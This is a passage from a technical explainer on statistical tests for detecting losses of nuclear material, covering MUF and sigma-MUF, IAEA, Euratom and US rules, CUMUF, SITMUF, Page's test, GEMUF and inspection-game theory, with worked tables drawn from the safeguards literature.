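| Plant | Sigma-MUF (kg) | Alarm line (kg) | Loss detected with 95% probability (kg) | Chance of detecting 8 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fuel plant, 400 kg a year at 0.5% | 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 99% |
| Burr and colleagues, 8,000 kg a year at 0.3% | 24 | 39 | 79 | 9% |
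| Worked example, 8,000 kg a year | 29 | 48 | 96 | 9% |
| Miller's estimate for Rokkasho, at 1% | 75 | 123 | 246 | 6% |

The small fuel plant meets the goal comfortably. The same rule also gives the largest throughput at which a plant could meet it. With a sigma-MUF of 1 percent, a plant could handle about 240 kg of plutonium a year before the detectable loss exceeded 8 kg. At 0.3 percent, the limit would be about 810 kg. A plant the size of Rokkasho would need a sigma-MUF of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03 percent of its throughput. That is about the target accuracy for weighing on an electronic scale, and no laboratory can sample and analyse dissolved fuel that accurately.

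Lowering the alarm line does not solve the problem either. To detect an 8 kg loss with 95 percent probability when σ is 24 kg, inspectors would have to raise an alarm even at a MUF of −31 kg, an apparent gain of plutonium. They would then raise a false alarm in about nine out of ten years in which no plutonium was lost.

### What the IAEA, Euratom and the United States require

None of the three authorities relies on a single number of kilograms above which a gap counts.

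The IAEA's goal specifies what inspectors should be able to detect. According to Lyman, an advisory group in the 1970s chose detection probabilities of 90 to 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. For plutonium outside spent fuel, inspectors have one month to detect the loss of a significant quantity. The agency may allow more time in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. An annual balance cannot meet a one-month limit, however small its σ, which is one reason to close balances more often.

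The IAEA also has expected accuracies for a whole balance, which depend on the type of plant. For plutonium, the figure is 0.5 percent of throughput in fuel fabrication and 1 percent in reprocessing. Lyman cites an IAEA standard of 4 percent for measurements of scrap. An operator whose sigma-MUF is much larger than expected has a measurement problem, even if the MUF is close to zero. The expected accuracies date from the 1970s, and the IAEA acknowledges in the Target Values that it has never revised them. It still accepts them as overall limits, but uses the Target Values to judge particular instruments and methods.

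For a time, the IAEA had a less ambitious goal, called the accountancy verification goal, for plants too large to meet the usual one. To set it, inspectors calculated the loss that accountancy could realistically detect at a plant by multiplying the expected accuracy by the throughput and by 3.29. For Rokkasho, the goal would have been Miller's 246 kg. The term no longer appeared in the criteria that the IAEA revised in 1991.

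In the European Union, the current rules are in Regulation 2025/974, which replaced a 2005 regulation on 6 July 2025, according to the European Commission. Operators must use a measurement system that meets the latest international standards or is equally good, and must keep estimates of random and systematic measurement errors. Bulk plants must also record the results of their tests for accepting a balance, "taking into account justified measurement and process uncertainties". The regulation's articles on accountancy do not specify an alarm line or a false-alarm rate. The Commission can set procedures for an individual plant in a separate decision.

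Operators must take a physical inventory every calendar year, no more than 14 months after the last one. If an unusual incident leads them to think they have lost, or may have lost, material, they must send a special report without delay. The rules have changed, but the old reporting forms remain valid until 16 October 2028, according to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a list of legislation kept by Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI.

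The United States has combined a statistical test with a fixed quantity. The NRC's *Statistical evaluation of material unaccounted for* (1974) explains an early version of the rule for companies licensed to hold nuclear material. They had to calculate a limit of error for each MUF. If a MUF exceeded both that limit and specified quantities, the company had to report it, give the probable reasons and say what it was doing about them. Requiring both conditions makes sense because a gap of a few grams might be statistically significant at a very precise plant without being worth a report, while a gap of several kilograms might be unremarkable at a very imprecise one.

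The US rules on accounting for nuclear material are now in Part 74 of the federal energy regulations. American specialists generally call sigma-MUF the standard error of the inventory difference, but they calculate it the same way.

American domestic rules are also designed for a different adversary. According to *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, domestic safeguards do not allow for the possibility that the plant itself has altered its accounts. The IAEA has to allow for it, since the state may be the one diverting material.

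### Miller and Lyman's objection

Miller argued that the IAEA should treat its detection goals as the standard for effective safeguards, and that by this standard safeguards at large plutonium plants were failing. Fifteen years later Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, concluded that little had improved. Lyman suspects that the agency dropped the accountancy verification goal partly to hide an embarrassing number. The IAEA could answer that 246 kg was a poor goal to keep, but dropping it did not make the 8 kg goal any more achievable.

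Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the conclusion. To show that measurements had not improved, Lyman notes that the expected accuracy for reprocessing was 1 percent in both 1990 and 2001. But the IAEA has never updated these figures, so they can't show whether measurements improved. The Target Values are better evidence, and they suggest that an error of 0.3 or 0.4 percent is possible on the main flows. This would reduce Miller's detectable loss from 246 kg to between 75 and 100 kg, which is still about ten times the goal.

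Those figures also leave out the material that is hardest to measure. Lyman gives the example of fuel scrap at Tokai-mura in Japan, which press reports in the mid-1990s said contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium. Much of the scrap was impure, and the best available detector could measure such scrap only to within 10 to 50 percent. Even at 10 percent, the error on 150 kg is 15 kg, and the detectable loss is about 49 kg, or six significant quantities. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap so that laboratories could analyse it properly. The parties did not reach a formal agreement until 1998, and the work was to take five years. Plutonium stuck inside equipment causes a similar problem.

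Lyman also thinks inspectors should accept more false alarms, arguing that people would tolerate this caution with plutonium as they tolerated strict airport searches after the attacks of September 2001. This would help at a plant where σ is a few kilograms, but very little at one where σ is 24 kg. If inspectors there accepted a false alarm in one out of five years with no loss, they would still detect an 8 kg loss only about 31 percent of the time. An operator who has to stop production every five years to look for plutonium that was never missing might also start to treat alarms as routine.

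A single annual balance at a large plant cannot detect the theft of enough plutonium for one bomb. Miller saw three ways to improve detection: smaller measurement errors in the chemical process, weekly balances and better measurement of waste. Each weekly balance covers less material, which makes a sudden loss easier to detect, but a thief could spread the loss over many weeks.

### What other safeguards would have to contribute

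Defenders of the system reply that nobody relies on the balance alone. Burr, Hamada and colleagues explain that plants that cannot meet the detection goals must accept additional measures and negotiate their extent. The plan at Rokkasho included seals, cameras and process monitoring, in which inspectors use data the operator collects to run the plant, such as the level, density and temperature of the liquid in each tank.

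Process monitoring is based on the idea that plutonium cannot vanish from a plant without some physical effect. If 8 kg less comes out than went in, the diverter must have changed a flow or a chemical process to send the missing plutonium elsewhere. The diverter might use weaker acid or a shorter cycle when dissolving the fuel, so that more plutonium stayed in the scraps of metal cladding and left the plant as waste. A computer model can use the acid concentration and the cycle time to predict how much plutonium the scraps should contain, and inspectors can compare this with a measurement. Because the scraps should contain very little, a few extra kilograms would stand out.

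A tank that should be idle is even easier to check. Inspectors compare its level at the start and end of the waiting period. Both readings come from the same gauge, so its systematic error cancels, just as it does for the opening and closing stocks in a balance.

Burr, Hamada and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data from an electrochemical processing plant with 13 vessels. They assumed random errors of 1 percent and systematic errors of 0.5 percent. The standard deviation of the daily balance for the whole plant was about 0.70 in the simulation's units, mostly because of the large amount of material inside the equipment. For the measurements at the input vessel alone, it was about 0.04. A theft of 0.2 units from the input would therefore be five standard deviations at that vessel, but less than a third of one in the overall balance.

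This advantage depends on where the thief takes material. If someone took a little from many vessels over a long time, the overall balance could be the better test, because it adds all the small losses together. More monitoring also means more tests, and each test needs a higher alarm threshold to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

Suppose the annual balance has a 9 percent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss and the other safeguards work independently of it. Those safeguards would then have to detect the loss about 94.5 percent of the time to bring the overall chance to 95 percent. Detecting a theft of one significant quantity from a very large plant therefore depends almost entirely on seals, cameras and monitoring. The balance alone would be enough to detect a theft of 80 kg.

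Nobody had shown that the other safeguards were that good. In 2015 Burr, Hamada and colleagues wrote that the benefits of process monitoring were recognised but "currently unquantified". They also explained how a thief might defeat it. The gauges measured a solution's volume and density, but plants generally had no instrument that continuously measured its plutonium content. A thief could therefore draw off plutonium solution from an idle tank and replace it with another liquid of the same density. If this took only a day, the concentrations further along the process could return to normal before anyone next sampled the tanks.

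Experience is also mixed. In 2005 the operator of the Thorp reprocessing plant in England discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for months, leaving a pool on the floor that contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Lyman points out that the operator and Euratom had described the plant's frequent accounting system as fully operational four years earlier. But the first warning came from the accountants, who noticed an odd difference between two sets of figures while several safety instruments were out of order. The plutonium never left the building, and no one was trying to conceal the leak. A state diverting plutonium would have a strong incentive to falsify the monitoring data, and in 2015 international inspectors still had no agreed method for checking that an operator's process data were genuine.

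## How are small losses spread over many periods detected?

A plant that closes its balance every month gives inspectors twelve MUFs a year instead of one, but a thief can still take a little each month. Suppose sigma-MUF for one month is 2 kg and somebody removes 1 kg of plutonium every month. The monthly MUF will average half a standard deviation above zero, which looks like ordinary measurement error, but 12 kg will be missing by the end of the year.

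Testing each month separately is a poor way to find such a loss, because twelve tests need a higher alarm threshold than one to keep the same overall false-alarm rate. *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy* (Annibal, 1990) gives the example of a threshold of two standard deviations (2σ), applied to gains as well as losses, which causes a false alarm on about 5 percent of single balances but in 60 percent of runs of 20 independent balances. For twelve monthly balances tested only for losses, the threshold has to rise from 1.645σ to 2.63σ to keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5 percent. If 0.5σ is missing every month, each balance has only a 1.7 percent chance of crossing that threshold, and the chance of at least one alarm in the year is about 18 percent.

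### Adding the MUFs together

The obvious remedy is to keep a running total, called CUMUF:

CUMUF after n periods = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFₙ

Over n months, a steady loss adds up in proportion to n, while the standard deviation of the summed independent errors grows only with the square root of n. After twelve months, the total loss in the example is 6σ and the standard deviation is √12 × σ, or 3.46σ. If inspectors test the total once, at the end of the year, the detection probability is Φ(6/3.46 − 1.645), or about 53 percent. For equal losses and independent errors, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection probability.

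If the thief takes all 12 kg in one month, the monthly tests will almost certainly raise an alarm, because the loss is 6σ and the alarm threshold is 2.63σ. CUMUF still has a 53 percent chance of detecting the loss, because it tests the total, which is the same however the thief divides it.

The running total for December equals the old annual balance, because each closing stock is the next month's opening stock, so all the stocks between January's opening and December's closing cancel out. Inspectors can test the running total every month to get an earlier warning, but they must then set each month's alarm threshold higher to keep the yearly false-alarm rate the same.

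A late theft is especially hard to detect with the CUMUF test, because the total by then contains the errors of every earlier period. Beedgen (1987), in *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA*, considered a model reprocessing plant with 23 balance periods. If 30 kg of plutonium disappeared in the last period, the test had only about an 11 percent chance of detecting it.

### Why one month's error affects the next

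Monthly errors are seldom independent, although the example has so far assumed that they are. If staff overestimate the stock on 31 January by 1 kg, January's MUF will be 1 kg too low, because the closing stock is subtracted. The same figure is also February's opening stock, so February's MUF will be 1 kg too high.

This gives neighbouring MUFs a negative covariance, equal to minus the variance of the stock measurement. According to Annibal, the resulting correlation ranges from 0 at a plant where errors in receipts and shipments dominate to −0.5 at one where stock errors dominate. Systematic errors in receipts and shipments instead create a positive correlation among all the MUFs, because a scale that reads high all year, for example, pushes every month's MUF the same way.

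Bonner and colleagues give examples of both for a small model plant that receives 4 kg a month. When its stock is 40 kg, the correlation between neighbouring months is −0.48 and that between other months is almost zero. When its stock is only 4 kg, neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.17 and other months 0.33. Doubling the systematic error raises these to 0.58 and 0.67. (The paper says that the stock in this last case is 40 kg, but the correlations fit 4 kg.)

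Errors at real plants can follow more complicated patterns. At the Dounreay reprocessing plant in Scotland, staff calculated how much material each spent fuel assembly contained, because they could not measure it accurately. They used the same calculation for the pieces after cutting the assembly up. Any error in the calculation appeared in every figure for that fuel until staff dissolved the pieces.

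### Removing the correlation

Most later tests begin by converting the MUFs into a series called SITMUF, for "standardized independently transformed MUF". For each period, the analyst subtracts the value that the earlier MUFs predict and divides by the standard deviation that remains:

SITMUFᵢ = (MUFᵢ − MUFᵢ predicted from earlier periods) / remaining standard deviation

For the second of two periods with the same σ and a correlation of ρ, this becomes:

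SITMUF₂ = (MUF₂ − ρ × MUF₁) / (σ × √(1 − ρ²))

Suppose ρ is −0.48, January's MUF was 2σ and February's was zero. On its own, February's MUF shows no sign of a loss. But if January's high MUF came from an error in the stock, about half of it should have reversed in February, giving a MUF of about −0.96σ. February's MUF was 0.96σ higher than that, so its SITMUF is 0.96/0.88, or about 1.1. The transformation helps detect theft because stolen material stays missing, whereas errors in the stock tend to reverse the following month.

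For a longer series, the analyst puts the variances and covariances into a matrix, Σ. According to Sandia National Laboratories, the statisticians Pike and Woods introduced the transformation, and Picard later showed how to calculate it with the standard Cholesky decomposition. The decomposition finds a triangular matrix C for which Σ = CCᵀ, and the SITMUF series is C⁻¹ times the MUF series.

If nothing is missing, the SITMUF values are independent, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The same alarm thresholds therefore work at any plant with the same number of balances. Predictions of each new balance also improve as the series grows. With a correlation of −0.5 between neighbouring balances, the standard deviation of the prediction error falls from σ for the first balance to 0.74σ for the twelfth, which makes a late theft easier to detect.

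The method is less helpful when the correlations are positive. A steady loss then looks just like a miscalibrated scale, and subtracting the prediction removes much of the loss from the result. An independent recalibration can solve this problem, but changing the test cannot.

### From the ratio test to Page's test

The sequential probability ratio test lets inspectors stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each balance they compare how probable the results so far would be with a loss of λ standard deviations per period and with no loss. For independent, normally distributed values y₁, y₂ and so on, the logarithm of that ratio grows each time by:

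λ × (yᵢ − λ/2)

Inspectors conclude that material has been lost if the total rises above an upper limit, and that none has been lost if it falls below a lower one. If the rates of false alarms and missed losses are both set at 5 percent, the limits are about +2.94 and −2.94. If λ is 1 and material is disappearing at that rate, the total rises by 0.5 a month on average and reaches the upper limit after about six months. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need eleven months.

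*Sequential Tests for Near-Real-Time Accounting* (Cobb, 1981) recommended sequential tests for plants that close their balances often. *Timely Detection of Materials Loss* (Markin and Shipley, 1982) compared the ratio test with Page's test and a modified version of it on simulated balances, judging each by its average time to detection and its chance of detecting an abrupt loss.

At a plant where nothing has been stolen, the ratio test soon ends with a finding of no loss, but theft could begin the next day. If inspectors instead kept the total running, months without a loss would drive it far below zero, and a later loss would have to make up that whole deficit before it could cause an alarm.

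Page's test solves this by resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

Pᵢ = max(Pᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k, 0), starting from P₀ = 0, with an alarm if Pᵢ > h

Here y is usually the SITMUF, k is an allowance subtracted at every balance, and h is the alarm line. Tests that accumulate deviations this way are called cumulative-sum (CUSUM) tests, and manufacturers use them for quality control. The following invented series uses k = 0.5 and h = 3.3.

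| Month | SITMUF (y) | Calculation | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 − 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 + 0.8 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.9 + 1.6 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | −0.2 | 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.3 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 2.1 + 1.9 − 0.5 | **3.5, alarm** |

No month comes close to the 2.63 that a separate monthly test would require. P was last at zero in month 2, which suggests that the loss began in month 3, so investigators know which records to check first. The same arithmetic works on any series of numbers, including counts of missing chips, though counts need different alarm lines.

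### Choosing k and h

The allowance k comes from the ratio test, which subtracts λ/2. *Page's trend test*, from Sandia National Laboratories, therefore recommends setting k to half the loss that inspectors want to detect, measured in standard deviations per balance. A small k is suited to detecting slow losses, and a large k to detecting sudden ones.

Inspectors then choose h to give an acceptable false-alarm rate, usually by simulation. A computer simulates many thousands of years without a loss, runs the test on each and records the highest value of P. The inspectors set h at the level that P exceeds in only 5 percent of those years. With k = 0.5, an approximate calculation gives an h of about 3.3 for 12 independent balances a year and about 4.5 for 36.

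Many analysts run two Page's tests on the same series, one for abrupt losses and one for slow losses. *Incorporation of Page's Test in the Separation and Safeguards Performance Model* (Cipiti, McDaniel and Burr, 2014) credits the idea to Barry Jones. For a model plant with a balance every ten days, it uses k = 2.8 and h = 0 for abrupt losses, and k = 0.5 and h = 3.8 for slow ones. With h at zero, the abrupt-loss test raises an alarm whenever a single SITMUF exceeds 2.8, so it checks each balance separately.

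The test settings were chosen to keep false-alarm probabilities below 1 percent and 4 percent, but they would produce too many false alarms over a whole year. A normally distributed SITMUF exceeds 2.8 about once in 390 balances, so in a year with 36 balances, the abrupt test alone would have about a 9 percent chance of raising a false alarm.

### GEMUF and the best possible test

If inspectors knew exactly how a thief would divide a loss between periods, they could use the Neyman-Pearson test, which has the highest detection probability for a given false-alarm rate. Its statistic is MᵀΣ⁻¹X, where X is the series of MUFs, M is the series of losses and Σ is the covariance matrix of the MUFs. If the errors are independent and equal in size, the test weights each MUF in proportion to the loss expected in that period. Equal losses give equal weights, which makes the test equivalent to one on CUMUF.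 If the whole theft happens in June, only June's MUF gets any weight. Because the best weights depend on the pattern of losses, no single test is best against every pattern.

GEMUF, from the German *geschätzter* ("estimated") MUF, is an attempt to get round this. Since the real losses are unknown, it uses the MUFs themselves as estimates of them:

GEMUF = XᵀΣ⁻¹X

For independent values of material unaccounted for (MUF) with a standard deviation of one, the test statistic is the sum of their squares. A few large MUFs produce a high total whichever periods they occur in, but many small ones add very little. Squaring also makes an apparent gain count as much as a loss of the same size.

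A single MUF is a very noisy estimate of a loss. Sandia National Laboratories' *GEMUF* describes a variant by the statistician Seifert that averages five consecutive periods, giving the middle one three times the weight of the others. This reduces the noise, but inspectors have to wait two more periods for each result.

The table compares the four approaches for the plant described at the start of this section, with twelve independent periods and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for the year. The figures for Page's test and GEMUF are approximate.

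| Test | 0.5σ lost in each of 12 periods | 6σ lost in one period |
|---|---|---|
| Each period separately | 18% | over 99% |
| CUMUF, once at year end | 53% | 53% |
| Page's test, k = 0.5 and h = 3.3 | 39% | 99% |
| GEMUF, once at year end | 15% | over 99% |

Page's test ranks second against the slow loss and does nearly as well as any other test against the sudden one. Lowering k to 0.25, the recommended value for a loss of half a sigma, raises the 39 percent to about 46 percent.

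### Comparisons on simulated plants

In a larger comparison, Bonner and colleagues ran 13 tests on 100,000 simulated years of 12 monthly balances each, with a yearly false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The table shows some of their results for the plant with a large stock, where consecutive MUFs have a correlation of −0.48.

| Test | 0.3σ every month | 3σ in month 1 | 3σ in month 6 | 3σ in month 12 | 1σ in each of months 6 to 9 |
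|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each MUF separately | 7% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 15% |
| Each SITMUF separately | 20% | 65% | 89% | 81% | 82% |
| CUMUF | 26% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 50% |
| GEMUF | 13% | 87% | 70% | 11% | 57% |
| Page's test on SITMUF | 71% | 82% | 99% | 56% | 100% |
| Two Page's tests on SITMUF | 74% | 83% | 98% | 80% | 100% |
| Best possible (Neyman-Pearson) | 82% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

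Transforming MUFs into SITMUFs makes small repeated losses much easier to detect. A loss of 1σ in each of four months barely shows in the separate MUFs, but testing the SITMUFs one at a time detects it 82 percent of the time. The second Page's test is most useful against a theft in the final month, because there are no later balances from which a slow test could gather more evidence.

CUMUF's 26 percent detection rate for the steady loss is misleadingly low. The correlations imply that a single test of the year-end total would detect this loss about 73 percent of the time, about as often as Page's test. The study instead checked CUMUF every month, using alarm lines that Bonner and colleagues do not claim were optimal. Unlike a single year-end test, Page's test can raise the alarm before December.

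At the plant with a small stock, where the correlations are positive, every test did badly against a loss of 0.3σ a month. Page's test on SITMUF detected it 9 percent of the time, and the best possible test only 15 percent. But this loss is much smaller in kilograms than the same multiple of σ at the other plant, because the monthly σ is about 0.1 kg here and 0.57 kg there. For some losses at the small-stock plant, Page's test worked slightly better on the original MUFs than on the SITMUFs.

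Which test appears best can depend on how researchers set the false-alarm rate. Annibal describes a comparison by Leitner and colleagues in which every test raised one false alarm per 100 balances on average. CUMUF performed best over a campaign of 23 balances, but it raised a false alarm in 74 percent of campaigns with no loss, compared with about 21 percent for tests on independent values. CUMUF's successive totals share most of their errors, so its false alarms tend to come either early or very late, which can't be seen from the average. Annibal instead compares tests that raise false alarms in the same percentage of campaigns, which is closer to what a plant operator cares about.

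Most comparisons also assume that the loss fits within the inspectors' accounting year. Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, considered a loss that lasts twelve consecutive months but can begin in any month. CUMUF's detection probability fell from 95 to 75 percent because the loss could be split between two years' totals. Page's test achieved 79 percent, and a scan test, which searches for a run of suspicious balances wherever it begins, achieved 94 percent. The scan test is well suited to a loss of this shape, whereas Page's test is, in their words, "often 2nd best" across a wide variety of patterns.

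In *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*, Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues in Japan used a simulator of a large plutonium fuel plant to compare tests on the original MUFs with tests on MUF residuals. A MUF residual is a SITMUF before it is divided by the standard deviation. They expected the residuals to be relatively sensitive to a loss, which agrees with the results for Bonner's large-stock plant.

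### What happened with real plant data

Simulations assume that the analyst knows the size of every measurement error. PROSA, a program from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, applied these tests to data from real plants, where the error sizes are much less certain. The user enters the MUFs, their covariance matrix and a false-alarm rate, and the program sets the alarm lines by simulation. Its first version used CUMUF, Page's test and the power-one test. The power-one test is also a cumulative-sum test, and it is certain to detect a lasting loss if it runs for long enough.

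*Statistical Near-Real-Time Accountancy Procedures Applied to AGNS Minirun Data Using PROSA* (Beedgen, 1988) applies the program to data from a May 1981 trial run with uranium at the Barnwell reprocessing plant in the United States. The data covered four processing columns and 19 five-hour balances. Beedgen at first assumed random and systematic errors of 20 percent in the stock inside the columns. CUMUF, GEMUF and Page's test raised no alarm, but the power-one test raised one at the eighth balance.

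The cause was an apparent gain of uranium, as the instruments on average recorded more leaving the columns than entering them. Beedgen also found that a fault had made one column appear empty for about 60 hours. The tests raised no alarms after Beedgen replaced those readings with the last good one, averaged the stock over five hours and assumed an error of 25 percent.

The trial showed that sequential tests can expose bad instruments and unrealistic error estimates. It was much less useful as a test of theft detection because the measurements were so poor. For a plant running as designed, with the original error estimates, Beedgen calculated that CUMUF could reliably detect an evenly spread loss only if it amounted to about 40 times the sigma of one balance, or more than 300 kg of the 570 kg that would pass through the columns. Adjusting the error estimates after an alarm is also risky,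 because an estimate large enough to explain any discrepancy would also explain a theft.

Underestimating the errors causes the opposite problem, false alarms. In another example, Beedgen's simulated plant had errors of 1 percent in its input measurements, but the program used 0.3 percent. Both CUMUF and Page's test went far over their alarm lines although nothing was missing. The alarms disappeared once the program used the correct figure.

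Bonner and colleagues tested how much wrong error estimates matter by varying the assumed random errors by about 30 percent and the assumed systematic errors by about 50 percent. For the loss in months 6 to 9 at the large-stock plant, the detection probability ranged from 11 to 92 percent for CUMUF and from 26 to 97 percent for GEMUF, but only from 96 to 100 percent for Page's test on SITMUF. Page's test detects this loss easily, so its results may not be as stable for smaller losses.

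### Why Page's test became a common choice

Page's test on SITMUF is popular mainly because inspectors do not know in advance how a thief will spread a loss across periods. The test is rarely the best for any one pattern, but it performs reasonably well against most, and adding a second test with a large k compensates for its main weakness. The calculation is simple, the alarm lines are the same for every plant with the same number of balances, and an alarm shows roughly when the loss began. Sandia uses the test in its MAPIT software, which *MPACT Safeguards Modeling*, a 2025 progress report, describes as the only open-source program for such analyses.

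A test's good average performance is less reassuring if a diverter knows the test and chooses the loss pattern it detects least well. Restarting the test every January also helps the diverter, because it discards any evidence of a loss that has built up by December. Burr and colleagues propose combining a yearly test with one that continues from year to year. The two tests must share the permitted false alarms, so the yearly test becomes slightly less sensitive.

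## When would a diverter take material, and which test is then best?

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have used inspection games to study how a diverter who knows the inspectors' methods would behave. In these games, an inspector decides how to check, and an inspectee decides whether to cheat, when, and by how much.

### Splitting a fixed loss

Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, describe the game for a plant that closes n balances in a year. The diverter wants a total of M kilograms and decides how much to take in each period. The inspector can use any test on the n MUFs, provided the test's false-alarm probability for the whole year is α. The inspector tries to maximize the probability of detection, and the diverter tries to minimize it. Both know Σ, the covariance matrix of the MUFs.

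The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. The inspector adds up all the MUFs and tests the total, which is the CUMUF test at the end of the year. The diverter takes an amount in each period proportional to that period's row sum in Σ (its variance plus its covariances with all the other periods):

mᵢ = M × (sum of row i) / (sum of all entries in Σ)

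To see why the diverter cannot do better, note that the summed MUFs have an average of M however the diverter divides the loss. Their variance is the sum of all the entries in Σ. If σ_T is the square root of that variance, then:

detection probability = Φ(M/σ_T − u)

Here u is 1.645 for a false-alarm probability of 5 percent. The split does not appear in the formula, so the diverter gains nothing by changing it.

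The inspector cannot do better either, because the plain sum of the MUFs is already the best test statistic against losses proportional to the row sums of Σ. The best test against a known pattern of losses m is the Neyman-Pearson test, whose statistic is mᵀΣ⁻¹X. The row sums of Σ are Σe, where e is a column of ones. If m is proportional to Σe, the statistic is proportional to eᵀΣΣ⁻¹X = eᵀX, which is the sum of the MUFs.

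A row sum is also the covariance between one period's MUF and the year's total, so the diverter takes most in the periods whose errors do most to blur the total. Suppose a plant has two periods with variances of 1 and 4 kg² and a covariance of −0.5. The row sums are 0.5 and 3.5, so a diverter who wants 4 kg takes 0.5 kg in the first period and 3.5 kg in the second. The detection probability is 64 percent. If the diverter took 2 kg in each period and the inspector guessed this, it would be 81 percent. (The figures are illustrative.)

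At Bonner and colleagues' large-stock plant, neighbouring months had a correlation of −0.48. If the correlation between other months is 0.01, the diverter should take about 24 percent of the total in January, 24 percent in December and 5 percent in each month between. The shares for January and December are larger because errors in January's opening stock and December's closing stock, unlike other stock errors, do not reverse within the year. The best possible test had an 82 percent chance of detecting an even loss of 0.3σ a month. Splitting the same total this way, by row sums, would reduce that to about 73 percent.

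The formula would fail if a row sum were negative, since nobody can divert a negative amount. For two periods, Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, found another equilibrium for this case, in which the diverter takes everything in one period. They also showed that this case cannot arise if the errors in stocks and transfers are independent.

### Why extra balances do not raise the guarantee

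The monthly MUFs add up to the annual balance, so an inspector facing the best possible diverter ignores all the intermediate inventories. Avenhaus and Jaech concluded more generally in 1981 that, for a fixed total loss and false-alarm rate, subdividing a balance does not raise the detection probability an inspector can guarantee.

This applies to space as well as time. If a plant has three material balance areas, a transfer between two of them is a decrease in one and an increase in the other. When both areas use the same measurement, its error cancels in the plant's total too. Similarly, dividing a country's chip balance into zones would not by itself make a fixed total loss easier to detect.

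Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh (1972), in *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)*, analysed a scheme that tested each balance separately. They noted that its detection probability depended strongly on how the operator divided the loss among the balances. Testing the total instead removes that dependence.

The result concerns only the detection probability against the worst split, but a diverter may choose a different one. When the periods are independent, for example, Page's test is much more likely than the total to detect a large loss taken all at once. The total also does not show where or when the loss occurred.

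The main weakness of testing only the annual total is that it ignores time. A diverter could take everything in January, and the inspector would not react until December. Avenhaus and colleagues explain that waiting improves the chance of detection, but prompt detection requires intermediate balances. They also warn against running every available test at once, because that would produce too many false alarms.

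Avenhaus and Zamir added a penalty for losses that go unnoticed after the first of two periods. The inspector then also tests the first balance. With one set of payoffs, increasing this penalty twelvefold reduced the share that the diverter took in the first period from 50 to 32 percent. The probability of missing a diversion hardly changed, falling from 61 to 60 percent. The diverter could also stop after a suspicious first MUF, but never did in the type of equilibrium that Avenhaus and Zamir could solve.

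The diversion game also assumes that the operator's data are genuine. If the operator might have falsified them, inspectors can use D, the sum of the differences between the operator's measurements and their own. For one period, the best statistic under suitable assumptions is MUF − D. *Verification of the Near Real Time Accountancy Data* (Avenhaus and Leitner, 1983) found that a different weighting of MUF and D is better over several periods. A falsifier has to keep the figures consistent from one period to the next, which gives inspectors more chances to detect the falsification.

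### What a false alarm costs

Where does the false-alarm rate come from? Safeguards authorities usually just choose 5 percent. Avenhaus and Zamir instead derive it from what each outcome is worth to the two sides:

| Outcome | Diverter | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
| No diversion, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| No diversion, false alarm | −h | −e |
| Diversion, detected | −b | −a |
| Diversion, undetected | 1 | −1 |

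The letters stand for positive numbers, with a and e below 1 and h below b. If β is the probability of missing a diversion, a diverter's expected payoff is β − (1 − β)b from cheating and −hα from behaving legally. The two are equal in equilibrium, so the inspector makes the test just strict enough that cheating is no better than behaving legally. A stricter test would only cause more false alarms.

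If false alarms do the operator almost no harm, a detection probability of 1/(1 + b) is enough to deter diversion, where b is the state's loss from exposure divided by its gain from success. A state that would lose as much from exposure as it would gain from success is therefore deterred by a 50 percent chance of detection. The 90 percent that the IAEA's advisers chose as a minimum would deter any state whose loss from exposure is more than a ninth of its gain from success.

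A heavier penalty does not always reduce the number of undetected diversions. In one series of calculations, Avenhaus and Zamir raised the operator's penalty for an alarm from 0.4 to 2.8 and then to 6 times the value of a successful diversion. The probability of diversion fell from 87 to 54 and then 41 percent. But the heavier penalty let the inspector use a more lenient test, so the probability of an undetected diversion rose from 12 to 38 percent before falling to 35. These percentages follow from assumed payoffs and are not estimates for any real state.

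### Dresher's game

Inspectors also have to decide when to visit. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons leaving an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The usual version of the game has n periods and m inspections. The inspectee can count the inspections as they happen and may violate the agreement once. An inspection catches the violation if and only if both fall in the same period.

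Suppose there are two periods and one inspection. The inspectee gets +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a detected one and 0 for behaving legally throughout. If the inspector visits in the first period, the inspectee can safely violate in the second. If the inspector waits, a violation in the second period is certain to fail, so the inspectee will not attempt one. The payoffs to the inspectee are therefore:

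| | Legal in period 1 | Violation in period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection in period 1 | +1 | −1 |
| No inspection in period 1 | 0 | +1 |

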